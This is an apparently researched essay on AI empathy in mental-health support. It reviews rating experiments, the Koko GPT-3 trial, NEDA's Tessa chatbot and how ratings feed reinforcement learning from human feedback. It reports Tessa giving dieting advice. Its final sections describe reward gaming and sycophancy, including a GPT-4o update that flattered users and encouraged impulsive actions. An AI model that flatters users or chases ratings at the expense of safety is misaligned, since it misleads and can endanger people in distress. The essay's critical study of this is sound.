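Labeling a reply as human or AI can strongly affect how trainee therapists rate it. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, describes a study in which 84 graduate students in clinical psychology read excerpts from therapy sessions, three by human therapists and three by a version of GPT-4. They rated the AI's excerpts higher when they didn't know the source. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred whatever they thought was human, and when the researchers revealed the true sources, they rated the human therapists higher. In Toronto, true labels had only narrowed GPT-4's lead. But these students were training for the job the chatbot was imitating, and the researchers had just misled them about who wrote the transcripts, so their final ratings may be a poor guide to what a client would think.

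A lower rating doesn't always mean that the person benefits less. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation benefited emotionally and psychologically whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Putting a problem into words may help regardless of who answers.

### Choosing a human but rating the AI higher

In the experiments by Yin and Rubin and their colleagues, the researchers chose the label each recipient saw. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human and an AI, and always told them the truth about the source. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked from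 a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it. They did this 16 or 20 times.

In the fourth study, each participant described six situations from their own life for which they would appreciate an empathetic reply, and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each. The researchers then had replies written for up to two of these situations, one from each source the participant had chosen. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and Prolific users wrote the human ones, with one writer per recipient.

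| Study | Participants | Situation | Human writers | Chose human | AI's lead (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined | Toronto laypeople and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 online | Their own | Prolific users | 58.4% | 0.26 |

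(The lead is for feeling heard, except in Study 1, where it is for reply quality overall.)

The preference for humans was consistent but not strong. In Study 4, participants chose a human about three and a half times out of six on average. Just under half of them chose a human most of the time, about a quarter chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly.

The ratings in Study 4 are less conclusive than they look. Participants rated one AI reply and one human reply, each to a situation for which they had chosen that source. If someone chose the AI for a dull problem at work and a human for a bereavement, the human writer had the harder task. The comparison also leaves out everyone who chose the same source all six times, including those most opposed to AI. Half of the situations were positive, so many replies offered congratulations rather than comfort.

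Participants may have chosen humans because they valued a person's attention for its own sake, even over a better-written reply. In the first three studies, they had many opportunities to switch after reading replies from both decks, and on average they still favoured humans. Not knowing how good the AI's replies were therefore can't explain much of the preference.

One common explanation is that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort, as psychologists told the Association for Psychological Science. Wenger and colleagues found partial support for this. Recipients who thought the writer had tried harder felt more heard, and in two of the studies this link was stronger for human replies. But in all four studies, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same text, which would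 be greater for a long, careful reply.

Participants in Rubin and colleagues' research also preferred humans when they wanted emotional engagement. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), they were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. That is strong evidence of a preference, but only for problems that can wait, unlike those of a person thinking of suicide at 2 a.m.

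### Which third-party findings hold for recipients

Recipients also prefer AI replies, though usually by a smaller margin than outside raters do. Blind raters in Toronto scored GPT-4 above the crisis-line volunteers by 0.83 points on a scale spanning four points, or 21% of the range. In Yin and colleagues' study, recipients scored Bing Chat above the human responders by 0.57 points on a scale spanning six, or about 10%. The change of rater may not explain the smaller lead, because Bing Chat was an earlier system and its replies were matched to the human ones for length.

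The label penalty was nearly identical in both experiments, at about 11% of the scale. It erased roughly half of GPT-4's lead in the Toronto experiment and all of the AI's lead in Yin and colleagues' experiment. The penalty matters more when the AI's replies have a smaller lead to begin with, but recipients don't seem to penalize the AI label more than outsiders do.

The claim about trained responders has weaker support. Only Wenger and colleagues' Study 3 used crisis responders' replies, mixed with those of the selected laypeople from Toronto. The AI led by 0.18 points for empathy in that study, compared with 0.83 over the research assistants in Study 2. Wenger and colleagues think the better human writing explains the drop. The situations may also have contributed. Those in Study 2 were all about suffering, while half of those in Study 3 were good news, for which GPT-4 had a smaller lead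 in Toronto. These participants also only imagined themselves as the recipient. No experiment here gave someone a crisis responder's reply to their own message and compared it with a chatbot's.

The finding is weakest for the relationship between writer and reader. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, recipients who knew whether a chatbot or a person had written the reply felt no more connected to the chatbot than to the person. Wenger and colleagues found that AI replies did not reliably score higher than those of good human writers on connection or on how authentic they felt. Outside raters have no such relationship to judge, and the three compassion items the Toronto raters used barely address it.

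### People who turned to a chatbot in a crisis

Researchers have to rely on what users remember for evidence from people in acute distress. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used an AI during a mental health crisis, which the researchers defined as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning. They recruited participants through Mental Health America, a non-profit, in May and June 2025 and asked each person to describe their most memorable experience. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates.

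About two thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT. The most common trigger was trouble with another person (40%), followed by a worsening mental health condition (28%) and feeling overwhelmed by life (25%). Four people had been actively suicidal. These situations are much closer to the work of a crisis line than a dilemma about a truck is, but most people were not describing a suicidal crisis.

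The chatbot users' reasons for their choice help explain why participants' preference for humans in the experiments may not hold elsewhere. A third feared that people would judge them, about as many had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. One wrote that their boyfriend was their only support, but "it was him I was having problems with". In the experiments, the researchers provided an anonymous human writer, so participants who chose a human took little risk of being judged by someone who mattered to them and no risk of disturbing a friend.

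Ajmani and colleagues point out that people in crisis often overestimate how much of a burden they are. A chatbot gives someone with this fear somewhere to talk, but it can't show them that they were wrong, as a friend could by being glad they called.

They most often used the chatbot to vent (44%), while 19% asked for advice about their situation and 11% asked for information, usually about symptoms. One person asked why their heart was racing and when to go to hospital, and another asked for help getting out of bed and brushing their teeth. So the warmth that raters reward matters to people in crisis, but some also need an accurate answer. An advocate for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also warned that repeated reassurance can feed the condition.

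Four in five respondents were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% tried a coping technique that the chatbot suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep. One person described the chatbot as "a life-saving bridge" that got them through the night until they could call their therapist.

We can't tell from these figures how often chatbots help in a crisis. Everyone in the survey had used one, and people who found it useful are more likely to remember the occasion and spend 45 minutes writing about it. People whose conversations ended very badly may not have been able to answer. The researchers did not ask for transcripts, so nobody checked what the chatbots had written. They also had no comparison group of similar people who turned to a human or to nobody.

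None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person, frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", gave up and went to bed. Many had little interest in helplines to start with. More than half had never tried one, and only three said that they would often or always be likely to use one. The paper reports these three as 5.6% of those who had used a helpline before, but they are about 6% of the whole sample and 12% of the 25 previous users.

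Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should prepare people to seek human help and tell them where to find it. For example, one advocate suggested that the chatbot ask, "do you have a place or person you can go to tomorrow for support?" A chatbot could also help someone work out what to say to that person. Ajmani and colleagues did not test whether their approach gets more people to call a friend or a crisis line.

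## Live deployments: Koko and the eating-disorders helpline

Koko and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), both American non-profits, have tried automated support on people who came to them for help. In October 2022, Koko let peer supporters send replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. In 2023, NEDA closed a helpline staffed by people and pointed users to a chatbot called Tessa, which it soon withdrew for giving harmful dieting advice. Neither organisation ran a controlled comparison, and most of the evidence comes from press reports and their own statements.

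### How a request reached a peer on Koko

On Koko, one user describes a problem, a bot passes the description on anonymously, and another user sends back a short message. The two don't hold a conversation. Vice reporters tried the service on Discord, a chat platform, for *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). The bot asked them for a topic, a description of the problem and their most negative thought about it. While they waited for a reply, it asked them to help someone else. They could start from a stock phrase such as "I've been there" and add a few sentences of their own, so even a reply written without AI could be partly ready-made.

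In the October trial, peers on Discord could also choose to write replies "With Koko". According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, GPT-3 then drafted a whole reply, which the peer could send, edit or discard. A person decided what to send, as in the TalkLife trial, but no published account includes figures on how often peers changed the draft.

Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced the trial on Twitter on 6 January 2023, saying it had provided support to about 4,000 people and covered about 30,000 messages. In *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Gizmodo took this to mean that peers had sent 30,000 AI-assisted messages. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports instead that Koko offered drafts for 30,000 posts and that peers accepted about half the time. That would average just under four AI-assisted messages per recipient, rather than seven or eight.

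### The ratings and the response times

Morris said AI-assisted messages scored significantly higher than those people wrote on their own (p < 0.001), and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. He apparently published no average scores, and he told Vice that Koko had no plan to publish the study. No paper or dataset seems to have appeared since.

With this many messages, even a small difference can produce a low p-value. For example, if recipients rated 15,000 messages of each kind and called 62% of the AI-assisted ones and 60% of the others "good" (invented figures), that two-point difference would give p < 0.001.

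Peers also chose when to use GPT-3. They may have asked for help mainly with posts they found hard to answer, or peers who liked the tool may have been better or worse writers than the rest. The TalkLife researchers avoided this problem by assigning supporters at random. The response-time figure has the same weakness if, as *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports, it compares peers who accepted help with peers who didn't. It probably measures how long a peer took to write a reply, which may be only a small part of how long the recipient waited.

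The ratings do have one advantage over those in the Toronto experiments, because they almost certainly came from the help-seekers. Koko had long asked recipients to mark each reply as good, ok or bad, according to *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018). If the scale was the same in 2022, people were judging replies to their own problems. But a recipient could choose "good" for reasons other than compassion, such as useful advice or a longer message than usual. Replies on Koko averaged only 223 characters, or about 40 words, in 2016.

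### What recipients knew

Morris wrote in his thread that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work", and that simulated empathy feels "weird, empty". Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI from recipients and that ratings fell after it later told them. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that Koko had not informed recipients, and *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says that users stopped rating the messages highly once they knew.

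Morris disputed this. He told Vice that every AI-assisted message had carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot", that recipients "could decide to read or not", and that users had learned about the bot when they joined. New Scientist amended *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) after he clarified this. He told Gizmodo that the "people" in his thread were himself and his team.

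That explanation is a little odd, since the team built the feature and already knew who wrote the messages. Morris's explanation to Vice makes more sense. He said that over time it becomes recognisable, "at least to me", which messages peers had left largely unedited, and that this changed how he felt about them. Nobody has published ratings from before and after recipients found out, so the trial is not evidence that their opinion of the messages fell.

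It is also unclear how many recipients understood from the note that AI had helped write the message. Koko Bot delivered everyone's messages, so recipients could easily have thought "in collaboration with Koko Bot" referred to the delivery. If most of them did, the trial was closer to a blind comparison. Otherwise, the AI-assisted messages scored higher despite any tendency to rate messages lower when they are labeled as AI-assisted.

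Morris told Gizmodo that the messages were well written but "sort of formulaic", and that Koko ended the trial after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile". His description fits the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues later found in AI replies. Morris's team could read many of the messages, so they may have noticed the pattern sooner than recipients, who typically saw only a few.

### An earlier experiment on Koko's users

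Koko had tested sending empathetic replies through a bot years before GPT-3. Morris and colleagues built a program that compared each new post with 72,785 old ones. When it found a close match, Koko's bot sent the user a reply that a peer had written to the old post, and presented it as the bot's own. Over about a month in 2016, the bot sent 3,770 of these replies, and peers wrote 43,596 new ones.

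Recipients marked 79% of the bot's replies as good or ok, but they were significantly more likely to call a peer's reply good. Some of the bot's mistakes came from reusing another person's words, such as addressing male users as female and repeating first-person stories, including one about struggling with an eating disorder.

In January 2018, the researchers tested the effect of the label alone. They randomly assigned 1,284 new users to two groups and gave both groups replies from peers, but told one group that the replies came from a robot. Of the users who thought a peer had written the reply, 60.6% rated it good, compared with 51.6% of those who thought the robot had written it.

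This is much better evidence of a label penalty among real help-seekers than the 2022 trial. The size of the penalty is less certain, because the bot introduced its supposed replies with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning", which might have lowered users' opinion of them. The researchers had hoped this introduction would make users more forgiving.

Morris and his coauthors had already argued in the 2018 paper that a machine's empathy may always seem inauthentic because it has no lived experience, and that people value the effort behind a supportive message. He gave almost the same reasons in his 2023 thread to explain the GPT-3 trial, which suggests he didn't learn them from it. His explanation may well be right, but the trial didn't test it.

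### The dispute over consent

Critics objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their informed consent and without approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research for risks to participants. New Scientist noted that most people who have used Koko's services are adolescents. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Gizmodo that anyone using untested technology on people seeking support should "overly disclose" what they are doing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked who would be accountable if the AI made a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the peers who chose to use it.

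Morris replied that the trial would have been exempt from consent rules at a university. He said users agree to Koko's terms, Koko collected no identifying information, and the trial involved no deception or added risk. He also called the feature opt-in.

The critics had little legal support. Gizmodo and Ars Technica had to correct statements that such research is illegal without consent. Edwards explains in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the federal regulation covers only federal research projects. Morris's case is weaker on ethics. The peers who wrote replies could choose whether to use GPT-3, but the people who received them had no such choice. Grohol (2023) points out in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* that the note didn't explain what "collaboration" meant or how to refuse it. Koko's introduction on Discord also promised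 "real people who truly get you".

The claim of no added risk depends on peers catching bad drafts, but they had no clinical training, and many apparently sent their replies in less than a minute. The charge of deception, however, is weaker if the note was there from the start, as Morris says it was.

Grohol also writes that Koko released its bot on two Reddit forums in January 2017 without warning, and that users responded angrily. He asks why Koko's advisers had not discussed the GPT-3 trial beforehand. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), Morris wrote that the clinical advisory board would now meet to discuss guidelines, including on IRB approval.

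Two months later, a second Koko trial drew similar criticism, though it had run before the first. According to Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023), it took place in August and September 2022, with people aged 18 to 25 whose posts on social platforms contained crisis-related words. Koko randomly assigned them to a standard message about a crisis hotline or to a one-minute "enhanced" response from a chatbot, without telling them they were in a study. Morris argued that asking for consent might have put people off taking part, according to Motherboard, Vice's technology site. This is a real difficulty in research on people in crisis, and one of the reasons IRBs exist.

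### Why NEDA closed its helpline

NEDA had offered support by phone and online for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in its last full year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Five or six paid staff and 90 to 165 volunteers ran it, and many of the volunteers had recovered from eating disorders. They increasingly heard from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse, though they were not crisis responders.

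NEDA said it could no longer take responsibility for such contacts, which had raised its legal risk and insurance costs. Demand had more than doubled during the pandemic. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of people who contacted it for the first time, and replies could take 6 to 11 days.

The staff suspected another motive. On 31 March 2023, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs, four days after they had formally notified it that they had unionised. In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), a helpline worker describes the decision as retaliation. NEDA denies this. The timing gives the staff grounds for suspicion, but the long waits show that NEDA also had a real problem.

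In March, NEDA linked its decisions about the helpline and Tessa. The chair of its board told staff to expect "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June, and an email to volunteers described a pivot to "a moderated, fully automated resource". According to Vice's *Eating disorder helpline fires staff, transitions to chatbot after unionization*, NEDA also asked volunteers to give up one-to-one support and become testers for the chatbot. NEDA later said that the two decisions were separate and that people had wrongly merged them.

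### What Tessa was built to do

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a course of eight short conversations about body image for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. Its designers had not meant it to replace a helpline, and the researchers excluded anyone who already seemed to have an eating disorder from their trial. According to WHYY, women who took the course worried less about their weight and shape afterwards than a control group, and the difference lasted at least six months. That is a good result for prevention, but it is little evidence of how Tessa would affect the people who used NEDA's helpline, many of whom were already ill.

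Tessa chose from replies that the researchers had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how they read up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users to find where those replies went wrong. They had wanted Tessa to be warm and encouraging, but that warmth caused some of the worst errors. When a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa told her to "keep on recognizing your great qualities!" It also congratulated a user whose healthy eating goal was not to eat.

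Someone who read only Tessa's praise would probably find it kind. The researchers replaced much of it with more neutral lines, so Tessa became safer partly by becoming less enthusiastic. In the second example, they changed the congratulations to thanks for thinking about the question, but admitted that Tessa still didn't address the user's plan.

The team also kept a module that checked for signs of suicide risk. It went off nine times, at least once by mistake. One user said she was "only hurting myself with these conversations" about her body. Tessa asked her about taking her own life, then sent a loop of irrelevant messages, and she never came back. The question was unwelcome because it showed that Tessa had not understood her, which is a different problem from the coldness that outside readers might see in a safety question.

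Later critics have argued that Tessa was never purely rule-based. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites as evidence Tessa's inappropriate replies and an AI component that detected the tone of users' comments. But that component only helped select a prewritten line. A fixed script can produce an inappropriate reply without any AI, because its writers can't foresee everything a user will say.

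### The dieting advice

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa mentioned "healthy eating habits" and, when Maxwell asked for more, gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* reports that NEDA at first dismissed her account. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

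Tessa, as the researchers designed it, could not have improvised such advice. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers to questions. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the upgrade and that it would never have agreed to it.

In October 2022, before Maxwell complained, the head of another eating disorders charity sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa encouraging her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this advice came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead Tessa's development, denied that her team had written it. According to Rauws, NEDA also reported an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines in early 2023. If he is right, NEDA had some warning that Tessa could produce new text, though its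 chief executive said she didn't know which incident he meant.

Chan and colleagues had recommended reading transcripts regularly even after a chatbot was finished, because later changes could introduce new faults. In their project this took no more than 60 hours over six months, which is little time compared with staffing a helpline. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone was still reading transcripts after the upgrade.

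A vignette study could not have revealed this problem, since it tests a fixed set of replies. A supplier can alter a product after an organisation deploys it, and evidence for the old version doesn't carry over to the new one. How Tessa's advice comes across also depends on the reader. Maxwell said that it "might sound benign to the general listener", and most raters recruited online are general listeners. They might well rate a friendly message about fruit and snacks as highly compassionate, while someone recovering from an eating disorder could take it as encouragement to restrict their food.

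Some later developers have still used scripted chatbots. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial of a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Supporting people on a waitlist is a more limited job than running a helpline, and closer to what Tessa's designers intended.

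### Outcomes that nobody recorded

People who received replies on Koko marked them as good or bad, but there is no sign that Koko later asked whether they felt better or had found other help. Grohol doubts that Koko measured harm at all.

Even less is known about the people who used Tessa after the upgrade. Maxwell and the charity head who complained in October both worked in the field and were trying the chatbot out, so the published examples don't come from people looking for help. No one has reported how many users received dieting advice or what they did with it. The reports also don't cover where people who would have called the helpline went instead. Some may have contacted 988, as NEDA suggested, and others may have given up looking for help.

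Raters in studies compare two replies that already exist, but for many people who contacted NEDA's helpline, the alternative to an immediate automated answer was a human one a week later. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer who found Tessa's links irrelevant to her questions, wondered why NEDA couldn't keep the helpline and use a chatbot to screen people first. With a chatbot that had passed safety checks, NEDA could have offered it to a random half of the people waiting, with their consent, and asked everyone a month later whether they had found treatment.

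## What the ratings are taken to show, and their use in training chatbots

Koko and NEDA recorded too little to show whether automated support helped anyone, so the argument about AI empathy still rests mainly on ratings. Researchers interpret these differently. Some think AI expresses empathy well enough to relieve a shortage of it. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, attributes the high scores to AI blending many people's words. Others think raters reward words that sound caring, which a writer can produce without caring. The disagreement matters in practice because AI companies also use human ratings to train chatbots, and a chatbot can learn to please raters without becoming more helpful.

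### Empathy in short supply

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom, asks how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, leaving aside whether a machine can empathise. It argues that human welfare could improve if more people felt heard and cared for. People tend to avoid empathising with strangers, empathise more readily with their own ethnic or religious group, and sometimes treat others unfairly to benefit someone they empathise with. Inzlicht and his colleagues saw none of these habits when they tried ChatGPT on prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments.

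The evidence that AI text seems empathic has grown. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) combines 13 studies and estimates a 73% chance that people will perceive ChatGPT as more empathic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an effect size of nearly 0.9. But the scores didn't come from the patients themselves, and six of the studies took patients' questions or clinicians' answers from public forums, which ChatGPT may have seen in training.

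The early study that Inzlicht and his coauthors relied on also compared answers of unequal length. As Quartz points out, the doctors' answers, which had been posted on Reddit, had a median of 52 words, and ChatGPT's had a median of 211. Health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. Quartz attributes ChatGPT's advantage to length, which goes too far, since models have also outscored people whose replies were longer than the models'.

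The claim that AI is impartial is weaker because it came from the four researchers' informal testing. Gabriel and colleagues later found that GPT-4's replies scored lower for empathy when posters seemed to be Black or Asian, though differences in what people posted about may explain much of the gap.

To relieve a shortage, AI only has to be better than what a person would otherwise get, such as the long wait at NEDA. The rating studies don't test this, because they never compared a chatbot's reply with no reply. Inzlicht and his coauthors asked for studies of people who receive the replies, and the later experiments with them found a smaller lead for AI than the studies with outside raters had.

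They also list ways plentiful empathy could do harm. People used to a tireless listener may come to find their friends cold. They may leave comforting others to AI and get worse at it, much as drivers who rely on GPS may forget their own streets. A chatbot that sympathises with everything could also encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner. The four consider it dishonest to hide from users that the empathy comes from an AI.

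### Many people's words in one reply

Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares the chatbots' high ratings to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair and found that their average was remarkably accurate. Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low, so independent errors largely cancel:

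typical error of the average = typical error of one guess / √(number of guesses)

If 400 people guess a weight, each is typically wrong by 40 kg, and their errors are independent, the average of their guesses will typically be wrong by only 2 kg. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that something similar "wears off the sharp edges" of individual replies when a model learns from millions of them. On this account, the result does not require superhuman ability.

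If Thornton is right, AI replies should be more consistent in quality as well as better on average. The ratings that Festor and colleagues collected fit this. Scores for how well the author detected the advisee's feelings had a standard deviation of 0.88 for GPT-4's advice and 1.17 for people's. GPT-4's scores may have varied less partly because they were nearer the top of the scale, where there is less room to vary. But on the item about sharing the advisee's emotions or situation, GPT-4 scored no higher than people and its scores still varied less. This is only mild support for Thornton's view, because one model following one set of instructions would probably write more consistently than dozens of people anyway.

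The analogy fails if taken literally. Two thirds of the Reddit replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed included something about the writer's own life, but none of the replies from the three models in their first study did. A model that reproduced the typical human reply would often tell such stories. The later training in which developers teach a model how to behave most likely removed them. An animal also has a true weight for guesses to centre on, while there is no single correct reply to someone who is grieving.

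Thornton also asks whether people should use AI for empathy. He compares it to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better, and argues that even clear benefits may not justify adopting empathic AI. Doctors have long faced this problem with placebos, because patients who improve on a sugar pill usually do so by believing something false. Likewise, an AI reply may comfort a person by falsely suggesting that someone cares.

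The comparison is most persuasive when the chatbot poses as a human. It is less persuasive when users know they are talking to a chatbot and still find the exchange useful, just as some patients report relief from placebos they know are placebos. But even if a helpline tells callers that a chatbot will answer, it could still be wrong to offer one if the money could have paid for human responders.

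### Performance and care

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks AI empathy lacks what people most want from empathy. According to Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025), she accepts that a chatbot can express an understanding of someone's perspective and signal a wish to relieve their pain. But she says it can't share the pain, and when it claims to, "it's just faking it". In a 2023 article she also argued that people have limited time and energy for empathy, so giving some of it to a person shows that the person matters. A chatbot gives up nothing when it attends to someone, so its attention doesn't show this.

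Festor and colleagues' results fit part of Perry's argument. GPT-4's advice scored higher than people's for detecting feelings (d = 0.50) and for being motivated to engage (d = 0.34), but not for sharing emotions or situations. Perry's argument also implies that an AI label should lower ratings, but in Festor's first experiment the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the four measures. However, those raters were reading advice to somebody else. Perry and her coauthors found that people who received replies about their own lives gave lower ratings to the ones they thought came from an AI.

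In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) object that the value of empathy can't depend only on what the recipient believes about it, since a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child thinks it is fake. They add that attitudes to AI can change, and that an AI devoted to one person might convince that person of their importance to it. They are right that the label penalty alone doesn't settle what AI empathy is worth. Their argument about a devoted AI is less convincing, because a company could give every customer an AI programmed to treat its owner as unique.

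Users seem to hold some of these views already. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described chatbots' empathy as programmed imitation, and some called it an aggregate of human experience, much as Thornton does. They did not dismiss all of it, and most drew distinctions based on whether the listener could resonate with them and care.

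Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton University, has criticised the experiments. She distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy, and argued in the Guardian that comparisons based on written text favour AI because they leave out much of what people do for one another. Inzlicht replied that psychologists have long used artificial tasks and written messages to study people, and that it makes little sense to reject these methods only when AI does well. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the results for short texts would hold in a comparison with a friend who comes over and stays the night.

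In a comment on Inzlicht's reply, D'Cruz, who co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, agreed that written empathy can be real, as in love letters. But he thinks that asking someone to "respond empathically" is asking for a performance, and that people can perform well without empathising. He thinks AI would do just as well if asked to sound passive-aggressive or bitterly envious, and that nobody would then conclude that it surpasses people at envy. On this view, the raters in Toronto judged how skilfully GPT-4 and the volunteers wrote in a particular style.

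### Experiments that could decide between them

These explanations can all be true together. Thornton's concerns where the wording comes from, the performance argument concerns what raters detect, and the shortage argument concerns whether the wording does people good. Each makes predictions that researchers could test:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can relieve a shortage | Randomly offer some people on a waiting list a chatbot, and the others the usual wait | The chatbot group is doing better a month later |
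| AI blends many people's replies | Have an editor merge ten people's replies to one message into a single reply of ordinary length | Raters score the merged reply about as high as the AI's |
| Raters reward a performance | Ask writers privately how much each message moved them, then have outsiders rate their replies | The ratings bear no relation to how moved the writers were |

In the second experiment, the editor should choose typical content without polishing the prose, because good editing alone could produce the same result. Researchers could also test a model before its developers train it on human preferences. If blending is enough, that version should already score well when prompted to reply.

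The third experiment is cheap to run, but it can't show that the missing care matters to the recipient. To show that, researchers would need to compare how recipients fared after getting replies that outsiders rated equally. In Gould and colleagues' study, callers did better when they felt connected to their counsellor, but all the counsellors were human, so the results can't separate the effect of sounding caring from the effect of actually caring.

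### How a rating becomes a reward

A language model first learns to continue text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful. Developers then show people pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict what people would choose. The reward model gives every reply a score, r, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

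probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Blinded raters in Toronto chose GPT-4's reply over the volunteer's in 74% of pairs, which would correspond to a gap of just over 1 point.

Finally, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can't pay people to read millions of replies, so they use the reward model in place of the raters. The raters are themselves substitutes for the chatbot's future users.

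A rating can be a good guide to helpfulness until someone trains a model to raise it. Suppose each comforting sentence in a reply adds 0.4 to its rating, each sentence checking on the person's safety adds 0.1, and a reply has room for six sentences (all invented figures). More careful writers ordinarily include more of both, so higher-rated replies also tend to be safer. A reply with three sentences of each gains 1.5 points. But a reply with six comforting sentences and no safety check gains 2.4, the highest possible, so training a model to raise its rating would push it towards leaving out safety checks. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

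There is no evidence that this produced the results of the rating studies. The researchers in Toronto got replies from a finished model, and nobody trained it on their compassion scores. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human preferences, which may have taught it a style that raters like. But those preferences covered many kinds of tasks, and people may have preferred some replies because they were better.

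Quartz suggests that the empathy studies may have rewarded agreeableness. This is possible, but a vignette about a loss gives the responder little to agree or disagree with. To test the idea, researchers could collect replies from one model before and after preference training, then have online raters score the replies for compassion and crisis clinicians score them for safety. If only the compassion scores rose, the training would have made the replies more appealing to raters without making them more helpful.

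### Models trained to please

There is better evidence that chatbots are too agreeable in general, which researchers call sycophancy. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and her colleagues tested 11 leading models. According to Quartz, the models sided with users 49% more often than people did, even when users described doing something dishonest or harmful. If people sided with the user 40% of the time, for example, the models would do so about 60% of the time. A single agreeable answer left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to admit their part in a quarrel.

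Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated the agreeable answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that trained a chatbot to earn such ratings would therefore be rewarding sycophancy. The participants were mostly asking about conflicts rather than a crisis, but agreement can do more damage in a crisis. Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language "in the wrong context, could actually be very harmful", and a conversation with someone who believes that others would be better off without them is such a context.

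Users' ratings probably helped make one version of GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI released the version on 25 April 2025, and it flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small trials had liked the new version, but some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off.

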